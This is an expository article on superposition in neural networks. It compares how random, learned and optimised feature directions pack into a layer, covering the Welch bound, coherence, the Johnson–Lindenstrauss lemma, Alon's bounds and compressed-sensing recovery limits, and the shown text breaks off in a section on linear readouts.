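# Random directions as a baseline for superposition: what learning adds to the packing of features in neural networks

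## Superposition, interference and the question of a random baseline

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions, d. In language models, d ranges from several hundred to several thousand. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture showing a floppy ear. Mathematically, a feature is a number that is zero for most inputs.

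The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. If feature i has direction wᵢ and value xᵢ, the layer's activation vector is h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ, or h = Wx, where the embedding W is the d-by-n matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to expect features to be directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

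At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a network that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could hold only d features. Text surely has more than a few thousand properties worth tracking, but most of them are absent most of the time. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, hardly any words in a corpus refer to Martin Luther King, so a dimension reserved for him would almost always be zero. Sparsity means that only a small number k of the n features are active on any one input. It makes it worthwhile for features to share dimensions, and so for n to exceed d.

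Superposition is distinct from neurons responding to several unrelated things, though the two often occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which neurons respond to more than one feature without superposition. Two features start on perpendicular axes, with one neuron for each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, which rotation does not change.

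### Overlap and interference

The overlap of two features is the inner product of their directions, both of length one. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. The simplest way to read feature i back out of the layer is the tied readout, which takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction:

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

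The first term is the value wanted. The rest is interference, the error that other active features cause through their overlaps.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three colours in two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and every pair has overlap −1/2. The table lists the readings when each active colour has the value 1. Its last column shows the readings after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

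| Active colours | Tied readout (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| red, green and blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are active, the output has the right colours at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, so no readout can distinguish white from black. Some partial mixtures are also indistinguishable. For example, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). Three features therefore fit into two dimensions only if they are not all active together.

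Every overlap in this example is negative, so a ReLU is enough to remove the errors. Positive overlaps also require a bias. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.1 and only one feature is active, at value 1. The readout for the other feature is then 0.1 when it should be zero. Adding a bias of −0.2 before the ReLU makes that value negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's readout to 0.8, which rescaling can correct, but a feature active at only 0.15 would be lost. A tied readout followed by a bias and a ReLU is a threshold readout.

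Sparsity also changes how often interference does damage. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference when only one of two features is active from interference when both are. It notes that for independent features, the chance that only one is active grows in proportion to the activation probability p, and the chance that both are active grows in proportion to p². If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, exactly one of a given pair is active on about two inputs in a hundred, and both are active on one in ten thousand. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, so the paper concludes that simultaneous activity stops being a concern for rare, uncorrelated features.

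Usage of "interference" varies. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) applies the term to the non-orthogonality of the directions. Distinguishing overlap from interference is useful in practice because overlap depends only on W, while interference also depends on the inputs and the readout. In the table, the three colours have the same overlaps in every row, but the error ranges from zero to total loss.

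An embedding of n features has n(n−1)/2 pairwise overlaps, and there are two common ways to summarize them. Coherence is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, which is the worst case. Mean-square overlap averages the squared overlaps over all pairs and so describes the typical case. An embedding can have a low mean-square overlap and still have the highest possible coherence. For example, if two features are assigned to each of d perpendicular directions, the mean-square overlap is as low as 2d unit vectors in d dimensions permit, but the coherence is 1, and no readout can tell apart two features that share a direction. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use this construction to warn against treating a low average as proof of a good code.

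### The toy model

The standard experimental setting comes from Elhage and colleagues. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they made up the data. Each entry of the input x is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, uniformly distributed, which leaves n(1−S) features active on average. The model compresses x into d dimensions and then tries to recover it:

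h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This is the threshold readout, with one bias per feature. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by an importance Iᵢ that represents how much the feature matters to the task. One small configuration has n = 20 features in d = 5 dimensions, with Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ. A larger one has n = 80 and d = 20, with Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ. A model without the ReLU serves as the linear comparison.

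Because the model reads out with Wᵀ, the same column of W both writes and reads a feature, which makes the feature's direction unambiguous. The bias lets the model output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a negative bias discards small amounts of noise.

Training adjusts W and b together. The columns of W are not constrained to have length one, so training determines each column's length as well as its direction. The model stores a feature if its column has length near one, and has dropped it if the length is near zero.

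### The objection from random directions

Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition is plausible by appealing to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d, and to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Random directions suffice for both. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) restates the toy-model problem with random feature vectors instead of learned ones.

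Two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average overlap of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096, and an overlap of 0.016 means an angle within about one degree of perpendicular. Nearly orthogonal feature directions in a large language model are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the model learned to arrange them, because an untrained matrix would have nearly orthogonal directions too.

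Researchers who build tools in this area routinely find that random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. It includes an optional procedure for pushing synthetic feature directions apart, but reports that at large widths the random starting directions were already nearly orthogonal. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which compares subspaces inside language models, calculates that the angle between random subspaces of the same rank in about 4,000 dimensions is roughly 88.7 degrees. It therefore treats measured angles close to that value as near-orthogonal.

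Two papers on the geometry of language models reported that the vectors for hierarchically related concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", satisfy orthogonality relations in Gemma-2B, a model with 2,048 dimensions. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reran the analysis with other inputs. Joy and sadness came out orthogonal, though as opposites they ought to point in opposing directions. Categories made of random, unrelated objects also came out orthogonal, as did concept vectors from a random, untrained output matrix. High dimension, which makes random vectors nearly orthogonal, is only part of the explanation, because the original method first applies a whitening transformation, a rescaling that itself pushes the vocabulary vectors towards orthogonality. But the untrained matrix went through the same transformation and gave the same result, which makes it hard to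 attribute the orthogonality to training.

A stronger version of the claim holds that training could not improve on chance even in principle. *How much superposition is there*, a forum post whose author credits the mathematics to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, argues that random placement is already close to the best possible at realistic sizes. The argument is that two approximations for the worst overlaps have the same leading terms, and it may not carry over to every measure. In the post's example, with about 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, each direction overlaps its closest neighbour by 0.14 on average, about four times the typical overlap of 0.036 between random pairs. The amount training could gain therefore differs depending on whether one measures typical pairs or closest pairs.

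### Four claims under one name

How much the objection hurts depends on what someone means by "superposition". At least four claims go by the name.

A space with d dimensions can hold far more than d directions with small overlaps. Random directions are enough to establish this geometric fact, so experiments on trained networks add nothing to it.

Another claim is that a given network uses this room, so that one of its layers carries more than d recoverable features. Small overlaps alone do not show this. Shi and colleagues' definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can read every feature back to within a stated tolerance. A layer could meet this definition even if later layers do not use what the decoder finds. Random geometry makes such use feasible, but only measurements on the network can confirm it.

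The random baseline poses the greatest challenge to the claim that training arranges the directions better than chance would. The average overlap is a poor test of this claim. By the Welch bound, n unit vectors in d dimensions must have a mean-square overlap of at least (n−d)/(d(n−1)), which is very close to the random value of 1/d when n is much larger than d. An advantage from training would then have to appear in the largest overlaps, in their signs, or in which pairs of features overlap.

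Finally, training may determine which features are represented. A random embedding with columns of equal length represents important and useless features equally strongly, because it doesn't depend on the data. Training can lengthen the columns of common or important features and shrink the rest to zero. It could do this while leaving the directions as random as they were at the start, so evidence that training selects features is not evidence that it arranges their directions better.

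### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The random baseline is the value a measurement would take if the feature directions were random and everything else stayed the same, though keeping everything else the same is difficult.

The expected overlaps between directions depend on n and d, so Borobia and colleagues compare each trained set with a random Gaussian set of the same n and d. One random set was enough at the sizes they studied, where the scores of seven such sets differed by at most 0.0005. In two or three dimensions, a comparison needs many random sets, because a few random directions may happen to spread out well or nearly coincide.

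The lengths of the vectors matter as much. Borobia and colleagues scale all columns to length one before measuring anything, and report that shrinking a few columns in a random set changes its score by more than the gap between any trained dictionary they examined and its random control. In the toy model, the choice of lengths also determines what the comparison tests. If the random embedding is given the learned column lengths, both embeddings favour the same features and any remaining difference comes from the directions. If its columns all have equal length, the difference also depends on which features the learned embedding favours.

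The data have to match too, in how many features are active, how large their values are and which ones occur together. Two embeddings with the same average overlap can perform differently on correlated inputs, because it then matters which features interfere with each other.

A comparison most easily goes wrong at the readout, because training fits the bias b to the overlaps of the learned W. If a learned embedding has only negative overlaps, like the three colours, a bias of zero works well on single-feature inputs. If random directions replace the learned ones and the bias stays at zero, every positive overlap passes through the ReLU. Much of the random embedding's error then comes from a bias fitted to different directions. The remedy is to freeze the random W and refit the bias on the same data.

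The tied readout also need not be the best linear readout for a given W. Shi and colleagues calculate how much larger its error can be when the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero and equal variance, and there is no noise. For a tight frame, a set of vectors spread evenly over all dimensions so that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the tied readout has n/d times the squared error of the best linear readout. With eight features per dimension, its squared error is eight times as large. Borobia and colleagues therefore split the measured error, relative to the theoretical minimum, into one factor for the directions and another for the readout.

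A refitted readout can make its interference look small simply by shrinking all its outputs. Borobia and colleagues show this with the same triangle of directions. Readout gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduce the largest interference term to 1/20, apparently far below the minimum of 1/2, but rescaling each reading so that its own feature counts fully brings the term back to exactly 1/2. A fair comparison therefore uses the same family of readouts, the same fitting procedure and the same output scale for both embeddings. If the learned embedding still has an advantage under those conditions, the advantage must come from its directions or its choice of features.

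## How closely random directions approach the best possible packing

The most that training can improve on random feature directions depends on whether one measures the average overlap or the largest. Averaged over all pairs, the squared overlaps of random directions are about 15 per cent above the theoretical minimum when the number of directions, n, is eight times the dimension, d, and the gap shrinks as n grows. The largest overlap can be reduced much more. With 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap in an optimised set is less than a third of that in a random set.

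### Exponentially many random directions

Coin flips are enough to show that random directions are nearly orthogonal. Give each vector coordinates of +1/√d or −1/√d, choosing every sign with a fair coin, so that every vector has length one. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d independent flips, each worth +1 or −1. For a single flip s and any positive number λ, the expected value of e^(λs) is (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2, which is at most e^(λ²/2). Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the chance of a large average:

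P(overlap ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λdε) · e^(dλ²/2)

Setting λ = ε gives the tightest limit, e^(−dε²/2). Overlaps of −ε or below are equally likely, so

P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/2)

Directions drawn uniformly from the sphere obey the same bound.

This tail bound applies to one pair, but n directions form n(n−1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair reaches ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is below n²e^(−dε²/2). If n is at most e^(dε²/4), this sum is below 1, so some draw must have every overlap smaller than ε. With a tenth as many directions, a random draw fails less than one time in a hundred. Solving n = e^(dε²/4) for ε gives a coherence of at most 2√(ln n / d), the bound in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) for random sign vectors.

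For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the formula e^(dε²/4) guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 raises that number to the fourth power, about 6 × 10¹⁷. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, however, the exponent is only 1.92, so the formula guarantees just six directions, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular coordinate axes.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is a more general result of the same kind. For any n points, in a space of any dimension, it guarantees a linear map L into d dimensions that changes every squared distance by a factor between 1−ε and 1+ε, provided d is larger than a constant times ln n / ε². Applying the lemma to n perpendicular unit vectors and the origin gives nearly orthogonal directions. Preserving the distances to the origin keeps each vector's squared length within ε of 1, and preserving the distances between vectors keeps each pair's squared distance within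 2ε of 2. The inner product of a and b equals (|a|² + |b|² − |a−b|²)/2, so after the map it can't exceed (2(1+ε) − 2(1−ε))/2 = 2ε. The standard proof chooses L at random, and the images of the n perpendicular vectors are the columns of L, so they are random directions.

At the sizes of real layers, the lemma guarantees few nearly orthogonal directions. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, found values from 8 to 200 for the lemma's constant in textbooks and lecture notes. Even with a constant of 8, he calculates that the lemma guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions with overlaps of up to about a third. For overlaps of up to 0.1, the lemma guarantees more directions than dimensions only above about 30,000 dimensions, whereas the direct argument from coin flips does so above about 3,200. The lemma gives a weaker count because it preserves the distances between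 points in any set, which is more than near-orthogonality requires.

### The typical pair

The sum of the squared overlaps has a minimum that no arrangement can get below. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves a version of this in a few lines. Put all the inner products into the n-by-n matrix WᵀW, which has ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the diagonal, and at most d of them differ from zero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d each, which makes it n²/d. The same sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. If m is the mean-square overlap, then

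n + n(n−1)m ≥ n²/d, and therefore m ≥ (n−d)/(d(n−1))

This is the Welch bound. A set reaches it exactly when the d nonzero eigenvalues are equal, which is the condition for a tight frame.

The random value follows from symmetry. Fix one unit vector and choose perpendicular axes with the first along it. The squared coordinates of a second, random unit vector add up to 1, and all d of them have the same expected value, so each averages 1/d. The first coordinate is the overlap, so the expected squared overlap is 1/d. Dividing by the Welch bound gives the most that any arrangement can gain on this measure:

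random / minimum = (n−1)/(n−d)

Five random directions in the plane have an expected squared overlap of 0.5, while the Welch bound on the average squared overlap is 3/8 = 0.375. Directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon reach this bound. Five of the ten pairs are neighbouring corners, which are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.309. The other five pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. The squares of these overlaps, 0.095 and 0.655, average 0.375.

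With twice as many features as dimensions, the ratio is almost exactly 2, so a perfect arrangement has about half the mean-square overlap of random directions. With n = 32,000 and d = 4,096, the ratio is about 1.15, and a perfect arrangement lowers the root-mean-square overlap from 0.0156 to 0.0146, or by less than 7 per cent.

The gain fades because a tight frame lowers a feature's total squared overlap by the same amount whatever n is, while the total grows in proportion to n. In a random set, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to (n−1)/d on average. In a tight frame they add up to n/d − 1, which is lower by (d−1)/d, or nearly 1. At n = 2d, the tight frame reduces the total from about 2 to 1, and at n = 32,000 and d = 4,096, it reduces the total from 7.8 to 6.8.

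### Limits on the worst pair

The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one, so the square root of the Welch bound is a floor on coherence. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a set reaches this floor only if it is an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame in which every pair has the same absolute overlap. Many combinations of n and d have no such frame, including five directions in the plane. The floor there is √0.375 ≈ 0.61, but five lines through a point in the plane must include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, so the coherence is at least 0.81. The pentagon reaches this minimum, so it is optimal on both measures even though its coherence is above the floor.

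For n much larger than d, the Welch floor levels off near 1/√d and stops rising with n. It can't be the whole story for very large sets, because nobody can fit unlimited directions on a sphere while keeping them a fixed angle apart. Alon gives a stronger limit, which he first published in 2003. If n unit vectors in d dimensions have coherence at most ε, where ε lies between 1/√n and 1/2, then

d ≥ c · log n / (ε² log(1/ε))

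for some fixed positive constant c. Rearranged, n can be at most exponential in dε² log(1/ε). Random directions achieve a number exponential in dε², so the best arrangement can improve the exponent only by a factor of order log(1/ε).

The proof strengthens the eigenvalue argument by first shrinking the overlaps. It raises every entry of WᵀW to the power q, which leaves the diagonal at 1 and reduces the other entries to at most ε^q. The rank of the matrix rises, but to no more than the number of ways of choosing q items from d kinds with repetition. If q is large enough that ε^q is about 1/√n, the new matrix has rank at least about n/2 by the eigenvalue argument, so d must be large enough for the number of choices to be at least about n/2.

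Suppose a trillion directions have overlaps of at most 0.1. Raising the overlaps to the sixth power reduces them to at most one millionth, which is 1/√n, so the new matrix must have rank at least 5 × 10¹¹. Its rank is at most about d⁶/720, so d must be at least about 265. By the union bound, about 11,000 dimensions are enough for random directions. Alon's result determines how the number of directions grows, but at particular sizes it leaves a wide gap between the lower bound on d and the dimension that the union bound gives for random directions.

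How close random directions come to Alon's limit depends on how fast n grows with d. If n is exponential in d, the tolerance ε stays fixed as d grows, so log(1/ε) is a constant and a better arrangement can improve on the coherence of random directions only by a constant factor. If n is polynomial in d, such as d² or d³, then log n and log(1/ε) grow at the same rate and cancel, and Alon's limit reduces to a coherence of order 1/√d. Random sets have a coherence of order √(ln n / d), so the theorem does not rule out an improvement by a factor that grows like √(ln n).

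Some known sets of directions overlap less than random ones. Luisto points out that in 768 dimensions, the vector with all coordinates equal and the vector with alternating signs both overlap every coordinate axis by less than 0.04, and are almost perpendicular to each other. Hadamard matrices, which are square arrays of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, extend this idea, and one exists for every power of two. Dividing the rows of the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by 64 gives them length one. Together with the 4,096 coordinate axes, they form a set of 8,192 directions whose largest overlap is exactly 1/64, or about 0.0156. The largest overlap in a typical random set of that size is nearly 0.09.

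Reducing coherence below 1/√d gains little, however. Alon shows that a binary code with a coherence of 1/√(2d) has fewer than 2d members, and the same calculation applies to directions in general. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than 8,192 directions can have pairwise overlaps of 0.011 or less.

### Simulated packings

Nobody knows the optimal arrangement of, say, 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions. The problem is a variant of sphere packing, which Luisto lists as solved only in dimensions 3, 8 and 24. Simulation can still show that a given coherence is achievable by finding a set of directions that has it.

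Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, simulated both random and optimised sets. For the random sets, he drew n unit vectors 1,000 times for each combination of n and d and kept the draw with the smallest coherence. The results fit

coherence ≈ √(3.03 ln n / d)

closely, with an average error of 1.3 per cent. For the optimised sets, he started from random vectors and ran 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the sum of all absolute overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60. At such a high power, the largest overlaps contribute almost the entire sum, so the procedure mainly pushes the closest pairs apart. He used values of d from 32 to 4,096 and values of n from 2,000 to 32,000, with the largest n only for d of 1,536 or more.

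The random formula could not describe these sets even with a new constant. Replacing ln n by ln(n/d) worked much better:

coherence ≈ √(1.29 ln(n/d) / d)

This version has an average error of 7.9 per cent, against 975 per cent for the refitted random formula. Unlike the old formula, it correctly gives a coherence of zero at n = d, where the directions can all be perpendicular. At n = 2d it gives 0.95/√d, close to the 1/√d of the Hadamard construction, so the optimiser does about as well as that construction at this size.

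For 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas give a coherence of about 0.088 for random sets and 0.025 for optimised ones. The Welch lower bound is 0.015, so the true optimum lies between 0.015 and 0.025. The random figure is for the best of 1,000 draws, so it is slightly lower than a typical draw would give. Counting the expected number of pairs above each coherence level gives a value closer to 0.094 for a typical draw.

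Luisto ran separate simulations that can be used to check Guha's result. He tried drawing random vectors, randomly projecting perpendicular axes from a higher dimension, and minimising an energy that rises steeply as two directions approach each other. For the first two methods, he generated twice as many vectors as he needed and discarded half to lower the coherence. The table compares his best results for 8,000 directions with the values from Guha's two formulas and the Welch floor.

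| d | Random (Guha's formula) | Luisto's best set | Optimised (Guha's formula) | Welch floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.231 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 768 | 0.188 | 0.082 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 1,024 | 0.163 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.029 |
| 2,048 | 0.115 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

Luisto's sets are consistently worse than Guha's, by a quarter at d = 512 and by almost four fifths at d = 2,048. He warns that his values are not close to exact, and Guha's optimisation seems to have gone further. But both found sets with less than half the coherence of random ones, even though they used different objectives. The exact optimum is uncertain, but optimised sets can be much better than random ones at every size in the table.

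The gain comes from reshaping the distribution of overlaps. The overlaps of random directions follow a bell curve, and with half a billion pairs, as in Guha's largest sets, some pair lands about six standard deviations out. Luisto's energy minimisation produced distributions with two peaks, one on each side of zero, most clearly in low dimensions. Many pairs have a moderate overlap, but none has a large one. The average barely changes because it starts close to the lower limit set by the Welch bound. Minimising the average directly doesn't have the same effect. Luisto mentions a popular mathematics video in which that approach gave good averages but strong outliers.

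### The claim that placement hardly matters

These simulations contradict the forum post's claim that random placement is already close to optimal. The post's measure, the average absolute overlap between a direction and its closest neighbour, lies between the overlap of a typical pair and that of the worst pair.

For random directions the calculation is straightforward. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors follows a known law, the beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d−1)/2. Let F(t) be the resulting chance that an absolute overlap is at most t. Treating a direction's n−1 overlaps as independent, the chance that all of them are at most t is F(t)^(n−1), so the expected maximum is

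∫₀¹ (1 − F(t)^(n−1)) dt

This formula agreed with the post's simulations of 4,096 to 32,768 directions in 256 to 1,024 dimensions. To leading order, it gives √(2 ln n / d), which rises very slowly with n. By this measure, ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions are less crowded than 100,000 in 768 dimensions, with average maxima of about 0.08 and 0.16.

This part of the post is correct, but its comparison with optimal placement is mistaken. The post surrounds each direction with a cap on the sphere that no other direction may enter, then calculates how many caps fit. It concludes that the smallest possible coherence is again √(2 ln n / d) to leading order.

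But some sets of directions have a coherence below this value. For 768 directions in 768 dimensions, the value is 0.13, while the coordinate axes have a coherence of zero. For 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.066, while the Hadamard construction has a coherence of 0.016. For 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, it is 0.15, while Luisto's set has a coherence of 0.082.

The error is in the size of the caps. If two directions are at least an angle θ apart, only caps of radius θ/2 around them are sure to be disjoint. The post's expression corresponds to caps of radius θ, which may overlap. Counting these larger caps gives a number of directions that certainly fit, because we can keep adding directions outside the existing caps until the caps cover the sphere. Better arrangements may fit many more. In terms of coherence, √(2 ln n / d) is approximately a value that is always achievable,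 but the post treats it as the lowest possible value.

Caps of the correct radius give a valid upper limit on the number of directions, but it is too loose to be useful. Luisto calculates that for overlaps up to 0.1, the limit is about 10¹³⁴ directions in 768 dimensions and about 10⁷¹¹ in 4,096 dimensions. For exactly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 10¹¹⁶, but the true maximum is 768. The caps in high-dimensional packings cover only a tiny fraction of the sphere, so the total area is not what limits their number.

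The post's conclusion doesn't hold under a different measure either. Every direction's largest overlap is at most the coherence, so a set with low coherence also has a low average largest overlap. The table shows all three measures for 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Measure | Random directions | Optimised directions |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.0156 | at least 0.0146 |
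| Average overlap with the closest neighbour | about 0.067 | at most about 0.025 |
| Largest overlap | about 0.094 (0.088 in the best of 1,000 draws) | about 0.025 |

Optimisation reduces the overlap by a factor of more than 2.5 on the post's measure. Random placement is nearly optimal only when the overlap is averaged over all pairs of directions.

The post is closer to the truth when n is far larger. The advantage of optimised sets depends on the difference between ln n and ln(n/d), which matters less as n grows. The size of the advantage at such large n is unclear, because Guha's formulas are based on sets of at most 32,000 directions. For ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, his one-parameter formula predicts a coherence of 0.057 and a version with four fitted parameters predicts 0.082, compared with about 0.12 for a random set. Nobody has tested either extrapolation. Ten trillion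 is only about d^3.3, so even this case is not clearly in the exponential regime, where Alon's theorem would guarantee that random directions have the right growth rate.

### Choosing between typical and worst-case overlap

Confusing the typical overlap with the worst-case overlap can change an estimate by a large factor. The forum post *some costs of superposition* used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to estimate the typical noise that one active feature adds when another is read. Its estimate for n features in d dimensions was √(8 ln n / d), which is 0.14 for 32,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. A commenter objected that the root-mean-square overlap of independent random directions is only 1/√d, which is 0.016 in this example, about nine times smaller. The post's author had assumed that the typical and worst cases were of the same order of magnitude, and accepted that this was probably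 wrong for large n.

The correction also changed the post's estimate of how many features can be active together. The author's original limit was d/(8 ln n), about 49 features at these sizes. Using the typical overlap instead raised it to d, or 4,096. The higher limit only keeps the total noise below a feature value of 1, and recovering the features reliably requires a stricter limit. In the discussion, the author suggested using the typical overlap to add up noise and the worst case to decide how many features fit. Another commenter was unsure which of the two matters more in practice.

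With a threshold readout, the answer depends on how many features are active. If one feature is active with value 1 and all features share the same bias, that bias must cancel the largest positive overlap in the whole set to keep the other outputs at zero, whichever feature is active. A bias of about −0.094 is a safe choice for a typical random set of 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, and −0.025 is enough for an optimised one. A feature active alone at 0.05 would still produce a positive output with the optimised set's bias, but its output would be zero with the random set's bias. If each feature has its own bias, as in the toy model, each bias only has to cancel the overlap with that feature's closest neighbour. The forum post's average maximum is then the more relevant number, and optimised directions still have a clear advantage.

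When many features are active, their contributions to a reading add up. If their values are independent and average zero, the variance of the sum depends on the squared overlaps between directions. Even a perfect arrangement of these 32,000 directions would lower the average squared overlap by only 13 per cent below that of random directions.

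## How many active features can be recovered from random and from optimal directions

The number of features that can be active at once depends far more on the decoder, and on which inputs it has to handle, than on the arrangement of the directions. With 32,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, a threshold readout can handle roughly 65 active features on typical inputs if the directions are random and roughly 75 if they are ideal. If it has to succeed for every combination of active features, it can handle only 7 or 8 with random directions and 34 with ideal ones. Most of these figures are estimates, because the published theorems give much wider ranges at these sizes.

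### Exact recovery by compressed sensing

An input is k-sparse if at most k of its n features are active. The activation vector h = Wx gives d equations for n unknowns, so infinitely many inputs would produce the same h, but sparsity rules many of them out. If two different k-sparse inputs gave the same h, W would send their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. This can't happen if every 2k columns of W are linearly independent, which is true of random directions with probability one as long as d is at least 2k. So 4,096 dimensions are in principle enough to distinguish all inputs with up to 2,048 active features. However, finding the sparsest solution means searching through a huge number of column sets, and a tiny error in h can change the answer completely.

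Compressed sensing replaces this search with ℓ₁ minimisation. Among all vectors x′ with Wx′ = h, the decoder picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

The three colour directions in the plane, for example, add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three colours leaves h unchanged. If only red is active, the candidates are (1+t, t, t). The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so the decoder correctly returns pure red at full strength. If red and green are both active, the candidates are (1+t, 1+t, t). The smallest sum is now at t = −1, so the decoder wrongly returns a blue of −1. If the decoder is restricted to non-negative features, the smallest sum is at t = 0, and it returns red and green at full strength, whereas the threshold readout returned them at half strength.

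By a classical theorem, when d is of order k log(n/k), a random W with high probability lets ℓ₁ minimisation recover every k-sparse input exactly. It is enough to guarantee recovery that W changes the squared length of every 2k-sparse vector by less than about 41 per cent. For any one set of 2k columns, a random W fails this condition with a probability exponentially small in d. The logarithm of the number of such sets is of order k log(n/k), so a union bound over all of them works once d exceeds a constant times that amount.

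The theorem does not specify the constant. If d had to be at least 2k ln(n/k), the limit for 32,000 features in 4,096 dimensions would be about 490 active features. With a factor of 5 instead of 2, it would be about 150.

No embedding can improve on this order, at least if recovery has to be stable. In *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) considered decoders that accept any input, even one that is only approximately sparse, and whose total absolute error is at most a constant times that of the best k-sparse approximation to the input. They proved that every W with such a decoder has d of order at least k log(n/k). The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) point out that the bound holds even for decoders with unlimited computing power.

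The proof uses the embedding to send messages. One person holds a long string of bits, another wants to know a single bit of it, and only the first can send a message. That message is known to need about as many bits as the string. If the first person encodes the string as a vector x and sends Wx, a stable decoder lets the second person recover the bit, so Wx can't be too short. This doesn't contradict the figure of 2k dimensions, which applies to inputs that are exactly k-sparse and measured without error.

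With an unrestricted decoder, random directions are therefore within a constant factor of the best possible embedding, learned or not.

### Why one layer cannot run this decoder

ℓ₁ minimisation has to settle all n features jointly, because the right value for one depends on the values of the others. Standard algorithms do this in many steps. They start from an estimate of zero, compute the part of h that the current estimate does not explain, read that remainder with Wᵀ, add the result to the estimate and set small values to zero. Then they repeat. Later steps subtract the interference from features that earlier steps have already found.

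The first step, starting from zero, is a threshold readout. One layer of a network can carry out this step because it multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, but it can't carry out the corrections that follow.

Several layers could in principle carry out several steps. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, argues that transformers have the capacity for this kind of decoding, but calls the link to how language models work speculative. He also tested whether extra steps help sparse autoencoders, whose usual encoder is a single layer, and found that they can, depending on the algorithm and the data. On activations from the image model CLIP, 16 refinement steps raised the share of variance explained from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the share stayed at 0.999. Replacing the language model's activations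 with the autoencoder's output raised its loss by 0.10 with the single-layer encoder and by 0.13 with the refinement steps. With a different iterative decoder, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it, the loss rose by 0.04.

### Linear readouts for every input

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. A layer represents features linearly if its activation vector is Wx. The features are linearly accessible if each feature i can be recovered by taking the inner product of the activation vector with some readout vector rᵢ. Elhage and colleagues' point that the next layer can pick out a feature in one step depends on linear accessibility.

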